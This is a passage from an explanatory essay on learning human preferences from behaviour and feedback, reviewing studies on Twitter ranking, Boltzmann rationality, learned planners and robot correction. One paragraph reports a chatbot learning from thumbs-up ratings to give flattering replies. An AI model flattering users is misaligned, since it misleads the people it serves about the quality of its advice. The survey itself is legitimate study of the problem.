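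Kleinberg and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they don't fit it to any platform's data. They also assume that the considered self's preferences are the ones that count, a judgement one also has to make about Bob and his cigarettes. They do cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and sometimes happier. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. One would expect this if heavy use were partly unwanted, but people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

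### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them on Twitter.

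The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

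The ranking affected what people saw more than it affected what they said they wanted. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets, so engagement was of some use as a guide. It did worst on politics, where the ranking chose much angrier tweets and people liked its choices less. Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the content of the tweets.

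The participants were online workers willing to install a browser extension, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They also read the tweets as part of a questionnaire, which isn't how people normally use Twitter. The study measured reactions to single tweets at one time, so it can't establish lasting effects. Milli and colleagues mention experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation over up to three months.

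The political results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the ranking simply gave users what they preferred. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, but it is disputed whether time spent shows what people prefer. The audit also doesn't show whether Twitter mistook engagement for preference or just wanted engagement. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, a well-meaning company could have built the same ranking.

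Twitter's internal data could also help here. Users could opt out of the ranking, so the company could have given a random group several months with each timeline and then let them choose. If most chose the ranked timeline, including people who had complained about its political tweets, that would support the view that they wanted it on the whole. Evidence about Twitter's motive would have to come from its decisions on changes that raised engagement but lowered survey ratings, or the reverse.

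### Problems with asking people

Milli and colleagues also built a timeline from what people said they wanted, using the ten tweets each participant rated highest out of the about twenty collected. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

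A feed built on stated preferences might therefore be calmer and more one-sided. The one-sidedness may be partly an artefact of choosing from only twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if they saw any. Still, the result suggests that some political bias remains when people stop to think. Readers' ratings can't settle whether a feed should cater to that bias, because the answer depends on what is good for them and for everyone else.

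Stated preferences also depend on when and how someone asks for them. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is a deliberate statement of approval, unlike lingering on a tweet, but it still misled OpenAI. Users rate a flattering reply just after reading it, before they find out whether the advice was any good. A survey a month later would avoid this problem, but it would rely on memory and fewer people would answer it. Surveys already produce far less data than engagement does, which is one reason platforms still rely mostly on engagement.

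Milli and colleagues tried a small correction. Participants could only answer yes, no or indifferent, which left many tweets tied, so the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without making the timeline more one-sided. The correction only chose between tweets that the reader had rated equally, so it didn't override anybody's answers, but the preference for civility came from the researchers.

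## Trials of methods that learn, widen or check the behavioural model

Some researchers have tried to deal with bad behavioural models by letting the machine learn how people plan, giving it a richer model, or having it check whether any of its explanations fit. Others keep the model and change the questions or the people who answer them. The impossibility result implies that each method needs some assumption that can't be inferred from behaviour, so a designer has to ask what the new assumption is and whether it is safer than the old one.

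### Learning how people plan

The most ambitious approach is to learn the planner, the rule that leads from a person's reward function to their behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Researchers can hold the reward function fixed and train the planner until its policy matches the person's behaviour, or hold the planner fixed and use the same procedure to adjust the reward function.

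If the planner and the rewards are both free to change, the network could settle on the negated explanation, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they add one of two further assumptions. The first is that the designer knows the person's reward function in some tasks. The method learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others. The second is that people are close to optimal. The network first learns to copy a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

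The tests used simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, discounted rewards hyperbolically, or misjudged the risk of slipping. The tests included each kind with and without Boltzmann noise. Both versions of the method received 8,000 complete policies, and the version with known rewards also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a machine obtains by pursuing the inferred reward function.

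| Where the learner's planner comes from | Average score |
|---|---|
| It assumes people are optimal | 67.0% |
| It assumes people follow the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| It learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| It starts from an optimal planner and adjusts | 86.4% |
| It starts from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning the planner raised scores by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with the Boltzmann assumption. But all five learners used a network that plans only approximately, and this lowered scores more than the biases did. Replacing the network with an exact planning calculation raised the score for an optimal demonstrator to 98.1%, from 86.9% with known rewards. The exact calculation assumed near-optimal behaviour, yet it also beat both learned planners on every biased demonstrator without noise. It failed badly on some of the noisy ones, scoring 8.7% on a demonstrator whose only flaw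 was Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was real but much smaller than the loss from approximate planning. That loss should shrink as planning networks improve.

A learner can predict behaviour well without learning a useful reward function. When the researchers moved the walls, the learner that started from scratch predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from an optimal planner. Yet the reward function learned from scratch was almost useless. It and the learned planner had adapted to each other, and nothing required the rewards to work with a different planner that tried to maximise them.

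Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version of this method "a promising first try", and their poker example helps to explain what the shared-planner assumption contributes. They suggest watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards to tell whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win. If she wants the money, she will then call only when she is winning. But this shows what she wanted in the earlier hand only if she has the same goal in both hands and isn't systematically defeating her own purposes. Both are normative assumptions that seem reasonable for Alice.

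They are less reasonable across very different tasks. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different areas, because they use rules of thumb suited to each. A planner learned from Bob's train journeys might be accurate about his train travel but leave out his craving for cigarettes.

### Measuring how reliable each kind of feedback is

A more modest repair is to keep the Boltzmann model but measure its rationality parameter β. Most researchers set β to 1 or some other fixed value, although people may find one kind of feedback much harder to give than another. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate a separate β for each kind. They choose a reward function, ask people to pursue it, and take the β that makes the resulting feedback most probable.

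Suppose a person steers a robot with an awkward joystick and picks the better of two moves 60% of the time when it is better by 1 unit. The person picks the better move 95% of the time when shown the same two moves on a screen. The fitted values of β are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for demonstrations and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for comparisons. If the person later demonstrates A but says that B is better, a learner with β = 1 for both treats the two as cancelling out. A learner with the fitted values strongly favours B, and it would take eight demonstrations of A to outweigh the one comparison.

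Ghosal and colleagues also show that setting β too low is safer than setting it too high. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. But the probability of a mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as β rises, so a learner that assumes a high β quickly rejects that function when the person makes one.

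In simulated gridworlds, a learner given 20 pieces of calibration feedback performed about as well as one that knew the correct β. In further simulations, people's errors weren't random. Fitting β reduced regret when people were short-sighted or attended only to the most intense part of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where fitting β helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

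The failures had two causes. For some levels of optimism, no combination of reward function and β came close to explaining the behaviour. For extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model fitted almost perfectly, but about equally well with every reward function, so the learner couldn't identify the right one.

The study with people had only seven participants, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because fitting β led it to request more comparisons.

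Calibrating β on practice tasks assumes that people pursue their own goals as reliably as assigned ones. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they need to "incept" a reward function into someone's head, which works in a grid with coloured squares but might not elsewhere. Calibration could even make matters worse for Bob. If he chose sensibly in every practice task, he would get a high β, and a learner that considered only a few possible strengths of preference would sooner assign a high probability to his liking smoking.

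### Discounting answers that look biased

One β for each kind of feedback still treats all of a rater's comparisons alike. Horter and colleagues set β separately for every comparison, using a language model as a judge. The judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

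Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If β is 1 for everybody, the Bradley-Terry fit puts the biased answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. Lowering β for everybody increases this lead. But if the judge gives the three biased choices a D of 0.8 and the correct choice a D of 0.2, the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6. The method can overturn a majority because it can give the two sides different values of D.

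Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated raters who usually chose the biased answer, then trained a language model on those choices. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the 2,900 test questions in the larger set correctly. The table shows the results after training.

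| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These are large gains, and performance on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed. But the gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds on which it did little better than guessing. The researchers also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where its verdicts were systematically backwards, and they chose k and θ using questions with known answers.

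The simulated raters make the problem simpler than it would be in practice, because every question had a correct answer and any rater who disagreed with it was wrong. Horter and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say, and reply that they intervene only where decades of psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That defence is stronger for the gambler's fallacy than for the choices between gambles that Slovic and Tversky studied, where most students kept to their answers after reading the arguments against them. A judge that flagged those answers as biased would be applying a normative assumption that these students had considered and rejected.

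### Treating a habit as one choice

People also tend to repeat their mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who knows the way to work and takes a slow route on Monday is no more likely to take it on Tuesday, because each day's error is independent of the last. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan, applies the exponential rule to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

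where J(π) is the total reward the person can expect from following policy π. The model also starts with a spread of policies that favours consistent ones. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but a person who has settled on a bad one will probably stick to it.

Suppose a commuter can always take route A, always take route B, or toss a coin every morning. Always taking B is worth 2 more in total than always taking A, tossing the coin is worth halfway between them, and β is 1. The model gives route A a 21% chance on the first day. Four days of A rule out "always B" and make the coin unlikely, so the model gives A a 93% chance on the fifth day. A model that treated each day's choice separately, with the rewards given and the same 21% starting chance, would still give A a 21% chance.

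Laidlaw and Dragan tested the new model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than chance in all three kitchens. The new model predicted them almost as well as a program trained on other people's games in the same kitchens, although it had less than three minutes of data on each player.

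Part of this gap came from pauses. In most of the recorded actions, players stayed put, and a version of the model with no information about the goal did well by predicting that they would do nothing. The Boltzmann model improved when the pauses were removed but still did worse than the other two. Robots trained with the new model cooperated better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, though their partner was a simulated human player.

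In all these tests, the players' goal of delivering soup was built into the model. Laidlaw and Dragan leave the inference of unknown rewards to future work, but the commuter example shows why the policy model might help. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that route A is better by 2 or that route B is. Under the day-by-day model, four days on route A multiply the odds in favour of A by about 190. Under the policy model, those four days multiply the odds by 6.5, and the factor never exceeds 7.4, however long the habit continues.

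This seems a real improvement for a learner like Bob's, which grew more confident with every cigarette. If it treated his smoking as one habit, ten thousand days of it would count for little more than the first few. The learner would still infer that he probably likes smoking, but it would be uncertain enough to justify asking him. However, the model underuses evidence from someone who reconsiders every day, because it treats fresh decisions as repetitions of an old one.

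### Noticing that nothing fits

A machine could also measure how well its model explains a person and learn less when the fit is poor. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by having a robot infer β and the reward parameters θ together:

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ old belief in (θ, β) × P(person's input | θ, β)

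If some θ explains the input well, the robot settles on that θ with a high β. If none does, a low β is the best explanation available. At β = 0 the input is equally probable under every θ, so the robot's beliefs about the reward stay where they were. (The robot considers only values of θ with the same overall size. Otherwise it could make up for a low β by doubling all the weights.)

Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficient movement, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When a simulated person perfectly demonstrated keeping the cup low, the robot inferred the right weights and the highest β. A real person's shakier demonstration led to the same weights with a lower β. When the demonstration instead showed keeping the cup away from someone's body, a feature missing from the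 model, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the possible weights, at the lowest values of β.

An invented version with numbers shows the strength of this check and its main weakness. A robot assigns equal probability to a person wanting the cup moved up, down, left or right. A push in the wanted direction is worth 1, a push in the opposite direction −1, and a push in either of the other two directions 0. The robot also assigns equal probability to β = 3 and β = 0. The person actually wants the cup kept away from their own body.

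First suppose that the person walks around the table and pushes the cup away from four different sides, so that it goes up, left, down and right. With β = 3, these pushes are very improbable under every reward function. Pure chance makes them about 940 times more probable, so the robot infers that its model doesn't explain the pushes and continues to treat the four directions as equally likely.

Now suppose the person stays on the right, beside the laptop, and pushes the cup left four times. The robot gives a 98% probability to the person wanting the cup moved left, with β = 3. Its designer might describe this as a wish to protect the laptop. If someone then moves the laptop to the other side, the robot will carry the cup straight over the person. The robot's model lacks the same feature in both cases, but the check detects the omission only when it makes the person's behaviour look erratic.

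Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If a person wants something the robot can't represent but gives input it can explain fairly well, the robot will attribute the remaining mismatch to noise. A richer set of reward functions makes such accidental fits more common. They suggest collecting more varied input, because even if the robot can explain each piece, there may be no single explanation that fits them all. This would help in the cup example if the person moved around, but not in Bob's case, because his smoking fits a liking for cigarettes on every day of the record.

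The robot's response after it detects a problem also matters. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask, which is sensible if somebody is there to answer, or that in some settings it could dismiss the correction and carry on. Milli and colleagues' robot instead obeyed orders it couldn't explain. If someone is pushing a hot drink away from their face, the robot's better response is to obey.

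### Asking about what the person neglected

A robot that can identify which parts of a task it has learned badly can ask about them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people can't attend to everything while demonstrating a task. Someone guiding a robot that is carrying a mug of coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but forget about the distance to a person nearby. An ordinary learner would infer that this distance hardly matters.

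Their robot sorts the features of the task into well-demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant ones. It finds the neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, and uses a language model to pick out irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing each pair to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Most of its questions are about the neglected features, because most of its remaining uncertainty is about them. It can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

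In simulation, sorting the features in this way improved the score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. The largest gain was 30.8%. The robot sometimes sorted features wrongly, and then it discarded something it had learned correctly and had to ask about it again.

Twelve people then taught the robot in the coffee task. Both the sorting and the explanations significantly improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and each made the other more effective. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting, so the study tested the value of good questions but not the robot's ability to find them. Participants thought that explanations made the questions easier to answer, but they didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing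 the features without guidance.

Those complaints point to the new assumption that when the robot tells someone to concentrate on the distance to a person, nothing else affects their answer. Suppose one movement passes farther from the person but closer to the laptop, and the participant rejects it to protect the laptop. The robot will infer that they want hot coffee nearer to the person. Even if people follow the instruction exactly, their answers can't show how to trade distance from the person against distance from the laptop. In the simulations, explanations helped at first, but when only one feature had been neglected, the results got worse again as the robot asked more questions. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the robot learns, but haven't yet tested this.

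### Teaching people to fit the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tries to make the behavioural model true by changing how people judge. It uses models like those Knox and colleagues compared, in which people judge a clip by its total reward or by its regret. The first intervention gave people the information they needed to apply the chosen model, but it was only a proof of concept because it required knowing the true reward function. The second trained people to follow the model, and the third changed the wording of the question. The new wording moved answers towards either model, but the effect was statistically significant only for certain models in certain settings.

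At best, this training can change how people answer without changing what they want. Shown one van approaching its destination and another driving away, a person trained to compare regret will prefer the first, while a person trained to compare total reward may call them equal. A learner that knows which training each person had can interpret both answers correctly.

The objection is that training people may change the evidence it was meant to clarify. Someone taught to look only at certain features may stop reporting the others, leaving the learner with cleaner data about a narrower question. Instructions alone can have a large effect. In the HH-RLHF dataset, asking raters about helpfulness or about harmlessness led to reward models that differed sharply on jailbreaks.

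Training people also weakens the usual test of a behavioural model. A good fit to people's answers before training is some evidence that the model describes how they judge, but a good fit afterwards may show only that they learned what they were taught. In a game with assigned rewards, researchers can still check whether the learning algorithm recovered the right ones, but nobody has a set of known correct answers for what people want from a chatbot. The method also applies only to people who agree to be trained, so it can't help with records of purchases, viewing or smoking.

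### Assistance with very many possible goals

Most of these trials involved a handful of features, and earlier work on assistance games was similarly limited. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), that work used about ten or fewer reward parameters, small grids, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The paper's own assistant works in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which the paper describes as closer to what people want from real assistants.

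This answers one practical worry, that a machine could never reason about enough possible preferences for uncertainty about them to be useful. It also makes the behavioural model more important. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ goals were equally likely, it would take about 1,300 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers to single one out. Nobody will answer that many questions, so the assistant has to rely on what it knows about likely goals and learn as much as it can from each thing the person does.

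*AssistanceZero* builds on methods for modelling human behaviour and for solving large games. If a person in a building game misplaces a block and the model doesn't allow for such mistakes, the assistant may infer one of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals that calls for a block exactly there. A larger set of goals is more likely to contain both the right goal and a wrong one that explains the mistake.

The table sets out what each remedy gained and what it now relies on.

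| Remedy | Test | Result | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known rewards | Simulated people in grids | 89.5% of possible reward, against 79.7% for the Boltzmann model | The designer knows some of the rewards, and people plan the same way in other tasks |
| Learn the planner from a near-optimal start | The same grids | 86.4%, against 79.7% | People are close to optimal and plan the same way across tasks |
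| Fit β for each kind of feedback | Simulations and 7 people | Better inference from difficult demonstrations | People are as reliable with their own goals as with assigned ones |
| Lower β for suspect answers | Simulated biased raters | 67.6% correct, against 1.8%, with three biased choices to one | The judge can tell a bias from a preference |
| Apply the exponential rule to policies | Recorded games with a known goal | Predictions almost as good as imitation | People are consistent, and good habits are more common than bad ones |
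| Infer β along with the reward | Robot-arm demonstrations | Low β when a feature was missing | A missing motive makes behaviour look erratic |
| Ask about neglected features | Simulations and 12 people | Scores 13.0% higher after five simulated questions | The robot knows what people neglected, and they attend to what it names |
| Train or prompt the judges | Experiments with people | Answers closer to the chosen model | Training changes how people report preferences and leaves the preferences alone |
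| Plan over very many goals | A building game | About 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals | The true goal is among them, and the model of the person's actions is accurate |
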